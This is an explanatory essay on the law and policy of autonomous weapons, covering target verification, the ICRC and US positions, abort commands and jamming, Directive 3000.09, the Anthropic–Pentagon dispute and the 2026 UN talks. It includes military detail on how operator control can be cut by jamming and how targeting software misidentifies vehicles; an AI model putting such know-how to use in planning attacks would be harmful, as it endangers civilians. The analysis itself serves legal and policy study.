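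These are good reasons to test machines against real soldiers, but they do not show that a machine would do better on the same street. A fair test would also have to account for errors that machines share. If one soldier in a hundred would mistake a certain farm tool for a rifle, a hundred soldiers looking at it separately will make about one mistake, but a hundred drones running a model that makes this mistake will probably all make it until somebody notices and retrains the model.

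## What must a person verify before an attack is lawful?

Even if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the people using it would still have to obey the law of war. Under that law, whether an attack is lawful depends a lot on what the attackers knew and did beforehand, not only on whether it kills civilians. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, so attackers have to know what the target is. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so they also have to know who is nearby and what the attack would achieve. The duty of precaution requires them to take practical steps to find out.

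One of those steps is target verification. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that each target is a military objective and that the treaty does not otherwise protect it. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Sari notes that the rule is also customary law, which binds states that have not joined.

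An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a farmer's truck qualifies by its use when it carries soldiers to the front and stops qualifying when they hand it back. Software may recognise the tank from a picture, but the truck looks the same whether or not soldiers are using it.

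The duty is to make an effort to identify the target correctly. When governments negotiated the treaty, Britain objected to a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had done so, because nobody could always do that. Whether a commander has complied therefore depends on the effort made, even if the attack hits the wrong thing or hits the right thing by luck.

Governments also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Under the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, attackers must seek more information even if their doubt is slight, which critics consider unrealistic in war. According to Sari's comparison of national standards, Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. A commander who is 60% sure that a lorry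 is a rocket launcher would meet Norway's standard but probably not France's or Spain's. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty needed depends on the military stakes and the danger of misidentification.

### Selection and verification in stages

Sari describes target selection as a gradual narrowing, whereas arguments about autonomous weapons often treat it as a single moment. His example is NATO's deliberate targeting. The alliance's political council first approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Staff then propose targets, and the narrowing ends only when the attacking unit confirms that it has the right object.

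An autonomous weapon usually takes over near the end of this process, when it searches for objects that match a profile. By then, people have done part of the selection by choosing the profile and the search area. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automatic, even in a weapon that finds its own target.

He divides verification into four parts, which the earlier example of the lorry carrying steel pipes can illustrate:

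- Gathering information might mean sending a drone to photograph the vehicle.
- Assessing its reliability means asking how old the picture is and whether a second report is only a copy of the first.
- Characterising the target legally means deciding whether a rocket launcher of this kind is a military objective.
- Individuating it means confirming that the vehicle about to be hit is the launcher, and not a lorry that has parked in its place.

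Identifying the specific target is central to Sari's argument. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as the actual people or things, not a category. Rocket launchers may be military objectives as a class, but that doesn't prove that a particular object is a rocket launcher. Court decisions support him. When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because they took place in certain zones.

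Prior approval is therefore not enough. Staff may have approved a target weeks earlier, and Britain's military manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. The out-of-date record of the school in Minab shows how much can change. If the duty to verify lasts until a person or a machine has identified the actual target, nobody can complete it when switching on a weapon that will search an area, because there is no particular target to identify yet.

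### Two weapons that divide the work differently

Sari tests this on two Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a drone that flies to a chosen area and can search for radar signals for about two and a half hours. It compares each signal with a library of enemy air-defence radars, dives at the radar if it finds a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Its operators do not need to know where the radars are before launch.

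The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with software that learns what a type of target looks like. Normally a pilot assigns each bomb its own target before release. The bomb's maker, Rafael, has said that whether it attacks a different target when the assigned one is missing depends on the user's policy, and that automatic selection of a second target might be added later. Sari imagines a wider use, in which a similar weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and follows its chosen target until impact.

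| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-type weapon searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Weapon detects radar signals | Weapon's camera detects vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | Weapon compares signals, to a standard people set | Weapon compares appearances, to a standard people set |
| Characterising legally | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profile |
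| Individuating | Weapon, by the signal that defines the target | Weapon, by learned features, while tracking the vehicle until impact |

Identifying a target is easier for the Harpy because the signal it detects defines the target category. A SPICE-type weapon relies on features that are associated with self-propelled guns but don't define them, such as a long barrel. It must also track the selected vehicle until impact. If the software adjusted its own target profile during use, it might attack things that nobody had characterised as military objectives.

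Even when the signal matches perfectly, the Harpy's user doesn't know what surrounds the radar. A signal can show that a radar belongs to an enemy air-defence battery, but not that it stands on a school roof. Sari argues that proportionality, too, can't be assessed until there is an actual target, because the expected harm depends on where the target is. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its data to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, though Sari reports nearly universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI is not good enough. Or it can abort the attack whenever it detects possible harm to civilians, which makes it much less useful, particularly if possible damage to any civilian building counts as such harm.

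### Must people finish the assessment before launch?

The ICRC's position paper, first issued in October 2025, argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, they must do so beforehand. The paper says they must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whichever person or object triggers it, anywhere in the area where the weapon operates and for as long as it is active. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

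On this view, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. The ICRC supports this by comparing such weapons to mines, since a treaty on mines applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. Machines may still perform technical tasks, such as comparing a signal with a profile.

Sari thinks this position is self-defeating. If only people may verify a target, and the actual target is unknown at launch, then no weapon that selects its own target could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones, since matching an object to a profile is part of verifying it.

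One possible answer, from the ICRC, is that a commander does not need to know which submarine will set off a mine if every vessel in the area that could set it off is an enemy submarine. This works when the mine is in deep water and responds to a distinctive sound, but the answer gets weaker as more kinds of object enter the area or the weapon's matching becomes less reliable. For this reason, the ICRC wants strict limits on what these weapons can target, and on where and for how long people can use them.

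In practice, Sari and the ICRC disagree about verification where civilians are present. Sari would let a capable machine perform all four parts of it if the military disadvantage of involving a person would far outweigh the added protection. The ICRC would not allow this, however capable the machine was.

The United States told the UN in 2024 that the law of war already provides the rules for autonomous weapons. In its view, that law binds people and lets them choose the method. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) expressly include weapons that engage targets the commander did not know about when the weapon was activated. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, commanders are to use such weapons with "appropriate care".

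At UN talks in March 2026, American diplomats rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The argument for flexibility is that a gun defending a base against drones may need less human input during an attack than a drone searching a city. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that many delegations considered the American wording too weak to protect civilians. *Human Responsibility Retained* also warns that human judgement can become nominal when operators face too many proposed targets, and cites accounts of Israel's Lavender system.

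The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) has not settled what a person must verify before an attack. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) asks states to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean a person must make every legal assessment, or only be accountable for it.

### One type of vehicle, one hour

A hypothetical case shows what each of the three positions implies. In the morning, scouts see three rocket launchers of the same model in a 5-by-5-kilometre area. That afternoon, a commander sends a drone to search the area for an hour and attack any vehicle its software recognises as that model. The drone has no data link. About four civilian lorries an hour use a road that crosses the area. In tests, the software recognised 90% of the launchers and mistook one in 50 lorries for a launcher.

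If the drone sees all four lorries, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a launcher is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. Searching for ten minutes instead of an hour would reduce the expected number of such mistakes from 0.08 to about 0.013.

The ICRC would probably call this an indiscriminate attack. In its paper, it gives the example of a weapon sent against a type of troop carrier when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The commander knows about the road and the error rate, and could avoid much of the danger by keeping the drone away from the road. The ICRC does not say there how small a chance would be acceptable, so it is less clear whether ten minutes would be short enough.

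On Sari's approach, the commander has characterised the launchers correctly, and the drone must individuate one. If all three launchers are still there, the drone will make an average of 2.7 correct matches and 0.08 wrong ones, so about 97% of its matches will be right. That seems high enough for reasonable certainty. But if the launchers have left since the morning, every match will be wrong. The drone cannot allow for this unless somebody has given it the age of the scouts' report. Sari's approach therefore gives the commander a strong reason to check again before launch, even though the drone does the final matching.

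The American position focuses on how the commander reached the decision. The Department of Defense, describing the 2023 update of its law of war manual, refers to "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time". A commander who had read the test results, asked about the road and considered the age of the report could defend the decision, but could not do so convincingly without having done any of this. This standard can be fair to someone acting under pressure, but two careful commanders might reach opposite answers, and an outsider would find it hard to prove either wrong.

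The answers differ much less if the drone is looking for ordinary pickup trucks that soldiers have taken over. No profile based on appearance can show who is using a truck, and the ICRC warns that such a weapon could attack fleeing civilians in similar vehicles. Under Sari's approach, people could not finish the legal characterisation before launch. An American commander would struggle to explain how they could believe in good faith that any truck the drone found would be military.

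They also agree more than one might expect about a launcher in an empty desert, and disagree most about a recognisable military vehicle with some civilians nearby. For example, a family might stop beside the launcher 40 minutes into the search. The ICRC would ask whether the commander should have foreseen this at launch, while Sari would ask what the drone could do when it found them. Without a data link or the ability to break off the attack, it could do nothing, which is a good argument against using this drone near a road.

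### What is "feasible" when checking is slow?

A feasible precaution is one that is practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A precaution that takes time can still be feasible. According to Sari, the military considerations can include the risk to troops who would have to look more closely and the other tasks that need the same reconnaissance aircraft. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* adds the availability of alternatives and the need to save certain weapons for more important or riskier attacks.

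A headquarters might think there is a 10% chance that the vehicle it has identified as a rocket launcher is really the pipe lorry. A second drone could settle the question in ten minutes, but there is a 20% chance that the vehicle will drive away first. The law has no formula for comparing these risks. If the vehicle is raising its tubes towards a town, many people could die during a ten-minute delay. If it is parked with nobody in the cab, the likely harm from waiting is that the headquarters has to find it again, so most commanders should wait. A building can't move, so a commander needs some other military reason not to check it.

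Sari reads "everything feasible" as requiring human involvement when a person could verify the target more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. He makes an exception when the resulting delay would practically eliminate the military advantage. That exception should be narrow, because a check can make an attack less convenient, or reduce the number of attacks in a day, without eliminating the advantage of any individual attack.

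The ICRC says that an attacker must also consider precautions that another weapon would have allowed. A commander who chose a drone without a data link therefore could not justify failing to check the target after launch merely by saying that the drone made it impossible. If a drone with a working link was available, the law may require the commander to use it. Heavy jamming would be a better excuse, if it would have cut that link too.

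Armed forces must also prepare to verify targets. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a UN tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use the available technical means to identify targets. A force with hundreds of reconnaissance drones can do more to identify targets than a militia with one, so it cannot easily excuse an error by saying it lacked information that it never tried to collect.

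### Who answers for an error the commander could not foresee?

A commander who did everything feasible and had no reason to expect the error has not broken the duty of verification. Convicting the commander of a crime would be even harder than showing a breach of that duty, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, but if nobody broke a rule, it probably has no duty under the law of war to compensate the victims. It may still choose to pay them.

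Someone else may have been able to foresee the error. Perhaps testers knew that the software mistook pipe lorries for launchers, but their report never reached the unit. The testers' superiors might then be to blame rather than the commander. *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement by the United States, recommends procedures and doctrine that set standards for commanders and operators, so that the state can hold them accountable under its own law. It also warns against unauthorised uses and modifications. Such standards help only if they also cover the people who test software and pass on warnings.

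In *Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft UN wording that responsibility cannot pass to machines. But excluding machines does not settle which person is responsible. In a debate recorded by the United Nations, one delegation argued that human control is necessary partly to establish who would be legally responsible. The CCW GGE on LAWS (2019) recorded disagreement over whether autonomy creates an accountability gap.

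People who doubt the gap can point out that ordinary weapons have accidents too. A missile may hit a house because a fin broke, even though everyone did their job. Learned software makes it easier to use an accident as an excuse, because the software can fail on a scene that looks normal to people, and investigators may never establish why.

The ICRC's paper does not cover accountability, but its rule on unpredictable weapons limits when a commander can excuse civilian harm as unforeseen. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand or predict to firing blind, which makes the attack indiscriminate. A commander who knows that nobody can predict what a weapon will hit cannot use that excuse when it hits a civilian. The commander could still use it for a rare fault in a weapon that was properly tested for the conditions and otherwise understood.

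It should also work only once. After the first mistake over a pipe lorry, any commander who has heard about it can foresee another, and a headquarters that failed to warn its other units would have to explain why.

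## What limits do governments and designers place on the machine?

Warning other units about a known error can limit the harm an automated weapon does. Designers and commanders can also restrict what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and they can give someone the means to stop it. Each control relies on something that may fail in battle, such as a position fix, a radio link or the crew's understanding of what the machine is doing.

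### Limits set before launch

A limit on where a weapon may attack works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. Suppose a commander draws the boundary 1 kilometre short of a village. A drone that loses satellite navigation may have to estimate its position from its speed and heading. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the error can reach 1 kilometre after 50 kilometres, and the drone could reach the village while its software still places it outside. To prevent this, the planner has to move the boundary farther from the village or program the drone not to attack when its position is uncertain.

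A time limit is easier to enforce because a clock needs no outside signal. The protection it gives depends on where the weapon is used, since an hour may be short in mid-ocean but far too long beside a road.

A limit on the number of engagements helps most when a weapon would otherwise repeat an error. If a gun's software mistakes a certain type of ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the gun might fire on all six ambulances in a convoy. If it has to stop after one engagement until somebody checks the result, it fires on only one before the check. The same limit has little effect on 30 drones with one warhead each, because each drone can make the mistake once. The commander would have to apply the limit to the whole group, and the drones would then need to communicate with each other or with a person.

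Limits on target type usually depend on the recogniser and share its weaknesses. Engineers can add a written limit that works independently of it. For example, they could prevent a gun designed to shoot down small drones from firing at anything more than 4 metres long. This would spare a light aircraft even if the recogniser labelled it a drone, but it would also let the largest attack drones through.

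Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after a set period, which matters most for weapons that lie in wait for a target. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN talks on autonomous weapons are also held, sets measurable limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Testers can check compliance with these limits more easily than with a rule that calls for "appropriate" judgment.

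### Controls that need a person

Anyone approving each shot needs time and separate evidence, as the Patriot and Minab cases showed. A crew returning to manual mode needs to know which mode the system is in and still be able to do the work by hand. In Iraq, the order to ready the Patriot launchers led to a launch because the batteries were still in automatic mode. Training can prepare crews for both tasks if they practise on cases the software gets wrong.

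After a mistaken attack, logs can help to prevent another. Investigators could reconstruct the flight of the Iranian airliner because the Vincennes had recorded its radar data. For a learned system, a useful log would also include the model version, the images the model received and what the operator's screen showed. An attack drone destroys its own memory on impact, so it has to transmit this record beforehand, and a jammer may block the transmission. Logs should also include the attacks that operators stopped, because otherwise nobody can count how often human supervision works.

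### What is an abort command worth?

An abort command sounds like the strongest safeguard, since it lets a person correct the machine at the last moment. Its value is roughly

chance of stopping a wrong attack = chance that the operator recognises the mistake × chance that the operator acts in time × chance that the command gets through.

If these chances were 50%, 60% and 80%, the command would stop only 24% of wrong attacks. These figures are invented, and each chance applies only if the previous step succeeded. Even a perfect radio alone would raise the result only to 30%.

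The three factors can also work against each other. The drone in the earlier example approaches a truck at 25 metres per second, and its camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 40 degrees.

| Distance to the truck | Pixels across the truck | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 6 to 7 | 40 s |
| 825 m | 8 | 33 s |
| 510 m | 13 | 20 s |
| 300 m | 22 | 12 s |

By Johnson's measurements, an observer needs about 13 pixels to identify a vehicle's model half the time. The operator gets that many at about 510 metres. A portable jammer beside the truck may cut the link at 300 metres, about 8 seconds later. If the video arrives 2 or 3 seconds late, the operator has 5 or 6 seconds when the picture is clear enough and an abort command can still reach the drone. That may be enough time to abort for an operator who already doubts the target, but one with no reason for doubt will probably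 still be watching when the link fails.

Designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its link to the operator. If it continues the attack, an enemy can remove the safeguard of operator control by jamming the link. If it breaks off, jamming protects every target nearby, and soldiers will want to turn off the feature that makes it break off. A compromise is to let the weapon continue only if the operator confirmed the target before the link failed, although the operator still cannot stop the attack if an ambulance arrives afterwards.

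The operator also has to understand that something is wrong. On the Gettysburg, a radio call to stop shooting got through, but minutes passed before the order to cease fire came.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress set a minimum decision time for autonomous lethal engagements. Such a minimum would address the 20-second approvals that officers described in Gaza if the law also covered targeting software. Missile defence would need an exemption. The crew in the earlier illustration had 13.5 seconds to decide about a fast missile, so a 30-second minimum would let the missile hit the ship. A longer wait also doesn't help if the operator has no new evidence to examine.

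### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains versions of most of these controls. Its central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for more input. The controls must show the system's status, which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts.

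None of this requires a person to approve each attack. In 2021, a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement, and CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* also overstates the directive when it says people must be able to override system functions when necessary. The directive links that ability to operator-supervised weapons, which are only one kind of autonomous weapon. The directive also adopts a general principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not explain how this applies to a drone with no radio link.

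Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Two of the officials, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

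The exemptions are wide. The table applies them to hypothetical American purchases of the kinds of system described so far.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a truck marked by a pilot | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | No | Defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Supervised gun that selects and fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption covers only objects as targets |
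| Drone that searches a valley for any tank of one model | Yes | Selects its own target, away from a defended site |
| Software that ranks buildings for attack | No, if it does not count as part of a weapon | The directive covers only weapon systems |

By this reading, the attack on the school in Minab would not have triggered a senior review, because the software proposed targets and people approved the coordinates the missile flew to. This is a good reason to take seriously CSIS's proposal to count the software as part of the weapon, although a review before fielding might have missed one outdated database entry.

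A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2023, the Pentagon would not say which weapons had gone through it. The early lack of reviews might mean that the armed forces were cautious and did not propose such weapons, or that the exemptions covered everything they wanted, but outsiders can't tell without a published list. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

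The directive calls for weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, but it also requires a new senior review when a previously approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those in the original approval. A model retrained for snow might need that review, or its developers might call the change a routine update. Either way, it would need new tests to confirm that safety features still worked. If those tests took two months, the retrained model could arrive when winter was nearly over.

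The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and expressly does not seek "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is sensible, because defending people sometimes requires firing, but it leaves the department to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Human Rights Watch calls the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

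### The rewrite and Congress

The June order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It does not appear to have produced a new text. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Someone revising the directive could use the memorandum to justify either stricter monitoring or a shorter review.

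Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. His most original concern is that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into attacking people in an allied country, and that the ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. This risk gives commanders a military reason to want thorough tests, even if they think diplomats worry too much about autonomy.

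Congress could also write limits into law. Repealing them would take another act of Congress, whereas a department can rewrite its own directive in a few months. Senator Mark Kelly proposed an amendment on autonomous weapons in 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July on rules a Senate panel had approved, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that committee drafts of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons policy. Provisions approved in committee become law only if both houses pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

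### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI can also set limits on its use. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those restrictions on 27 February. It then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association, including designating it a supply-chain risk.

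Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, so he objected mainly to using them now. Evidence on how learned models fail in unfamiliar conditions supports his caution, although most of it concerns image recognisers, not language models like Anthropic's.

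The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and military commanders should decide, because they answer for the use of force and a company's managers do not. The June memorandum contains a practical version of this argument. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, or disable or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander would have good reason to worry if a supplier could withdraw a planning tool in the middle of a campaign.

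But the argument does not settle what the government itself should forbid. "Any lawful use" includes fully autonomous weapons wherever the law allows them, and neither the law of war nor the directive bans them outright. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the decision of 27 February as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be too strong, since the directive remained in force. OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. That reference may give little protection if the Pentagon can change the policy.

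The dispute also did not address the most common use of AI in targeting, which is preparing targets for people to approve. Anthropic objected to machines that select and attack targets without a person. Its model Claude was part of the Maven system, which prepared targets for human approval in the war with Iran. The contract restriction could not have prevented the strike on Minab, where a person almost certainly gave the final approval.

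### The Red Cross proposals and the UN draft

The ICRC has proposed two bans since 2021. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on:

- target types, so that weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
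- duration, area and scale of use
- situations, so that people use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- operation, so that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

Phalanx at sea could probably meet these conditions, and a mine like CAPTOR in deep water could probably meet all of them except human supervision. The ban on targeting people would rule out a sentry gun that selected and shot intruders by itself, even in a fenced area with no civilians. Opponents of the ban can object that such a gun might make fewer mistakes than a frightened guard. The ICRC's reply is partly ethical, in that it does not think a machine should make life-and-death decisions about people, however accurate it is.

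Since 2024, the UN expert group has worked on a "rolling text" that its chair proposed as a starting point. The December 2025 version, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would prohibit using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. It would also bar states from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in the smallest numbers needed for training and countermeasures. These bans add little to existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians. The second ban would cover very few weapons, because nearly any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, such as in an empty desert.

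The more important part is the call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that in early 2026 the chair moved this phrase from the section on existing law to the section on new duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move fits the American view that existing law does not require control in this sense. It also means that states would take on the duty only by agreeing to it.

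The chair also restored "identify" alongside "select and engage" in the definition, which could create a loophole. If a person identified a group of vehicles as hostile and the weapon chose which to hit, a government might claim that the rules did not apply because the weapon had not identified the vehicles. The chair added a paragraph to address concerns that the definition had become narrower. The June 2026 draft's wording on combined systems could also cover targeting software connected to launchers.

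Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the text does not explicitly ban weapons that inherently lack human judgement and control, though it sets duties on both. Human Rights Watch also wants the group to restore a deleted sentence that called for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. The sentence would have moved the text closer to the ICRC's first ban. Explainability could be hard to achieve with a learned model, but testers can at least try to measure predictability and reliability.

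Much of the argument in Geneva is over single words. The United States, for example, insists on "judgement" instead of "control". United Nations transcripts of one debate show Greece accepting "control and human judgment" instead of its preferred wording because the text made clear that humans exercised the control. The choice matters in practice because a commander can exercise judgement in good faith and then lose all influence over the weapon, whereas control suggests that somebody can still affect what happens, or at least set close limits on it beforehand.

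### What governments agreed in November

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, slightly more than half of its 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block an agreement.

On 21 November the conference failed to agree on negotiations for a binding treaty. JURIST reports that it instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a set of voluntary commitments. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Three days before the decision,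 it had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They and their supporters argue that existing law was not designed for machines that make targeting decisions. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The earlier figure of about 70 counted only states ready to negotiate on the draft, which is a stricter test, so the increase does not prove that nearly 30 governments changed their positions.

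The United States favours voluntary norms. It argues that no single standard fits every weapon, and that rivals who ignored a fixed standard would gain an advantage. It also argues that autonomy can protect civilians. The June memorandum states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". A paper the United States gave the UN group in 2018 offered examples, including munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that helps commanders notice civilians, and automatic guidance that makes a weapon more likely to hit the chosen target.

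These benefits can be real, but most of the examples do not require a machine to choose what to attack. A treaty could restrict target selection and still allow self-destructing shells and better guidance. The American argument is stronger for a weapon that would choose targets more accurately than the available soldiers, or that could wait longer before firing because it has no crew at risk. Governments would need field tests to show that a particular weapon does either, and few have published any.

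Russia maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections at the conference. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement.

China took a different position in a 2022 paper for the UN group, supporting a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a working off switch would exempt it, even if the operator had no time to use the switch. China can therefore support a ban while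 developing nearly every weapon its armed forces are likely to want.

Sceptics of a treaty can also argue that compliance would be hard to check. A drone that needs approval for each attack one day may select its own targets the next, after a software change. Inspectors could not detect this by counting drones. Logs could help after an incident, if a government agreed to share them.

Treaty supporters can reply that the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them widely, and that the United States, Russia and China all joined. But those lasers were easier to define and less useful than autonomous drones. Supporters could also avoid the convention's consensus rule by negotiating outside it, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But none of the three powers joined the mine ban, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might mostly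 bind countries that were already cautious.

### Judgement spread over design, command and operation

Some specialists think the debate about control focuses too much on the person who fires the weapon. Some, including the legal scholar Lena Trabucco, would spread human judgement across a weapon's design, command and operation. A related proposal uses the term "meaningful human command". Under such schemes, engineers decide which errors are tolerable, commanders decide where and when to use the weapon, and operators watch for changes, so no single person has to control each shot.

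This approach describes many military decisions better than the image of one officer pressing a button. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to make up for weaknesses in rules that other people had written. A better decision by engineers or trainers years earlier might have saved the jet more reliably than a quicker operator. The approach also suits fast weapons, whose operators have almost nothing to decide once a missile appears.

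States that want a treaty accept part of this, and several call for human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. But they object to earlier judgement replacing control over the attack. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) attributes the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons to the user not choosing, or even knowing, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Stop Killer Robots made a similar point about the draft's phrase "chain of human command and control", telling the UN group in March that chains of command are always human and that responsibility requires meaningful control over the weapon itself.

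Dividing judgement among engineers, commanders and operators can go wrong, as the pipe lorry example shows. Suppose the engineers know that their software confuses pipes with launch tubes, but not where the weapon will be used. The commander knows that a building site has opened in the search area, but not that the software makes this mistake. The operator knows neither fact and has no live picture. All three have done their jobs carefully, but nobody knows that the drone is about to attack a delivery of pipes.

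Supporters of distributed judgement can answer that a ship's captain who switches on Phalanx does not know which missile it will hit either. But the captain knows that almost anything flying fast and low towards the ship will be a missile, as long as friendly aircraft keep clear. The drone's commander knows much less about what the software will classify as a launcher on a road with civilian traffic.

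One remedy is to require a named commander to combine the separate pieces of knowledge before launch. The commander would read the list of known confusions, compare it with a recent picture of the area, and set a time limit short enough for the picture to remain useful. In the example, a commander who saw "pipe lorries" on the engineers' list and a photograph of the building site would probably cancel the attack or move it away from the road. The commander would still not know which vehicle the drone would choose. If the list were long and the area busy, the commander might be unable to rule out a strike on a civilian vehicle, and would then need a weapon with a working link or a different plan.
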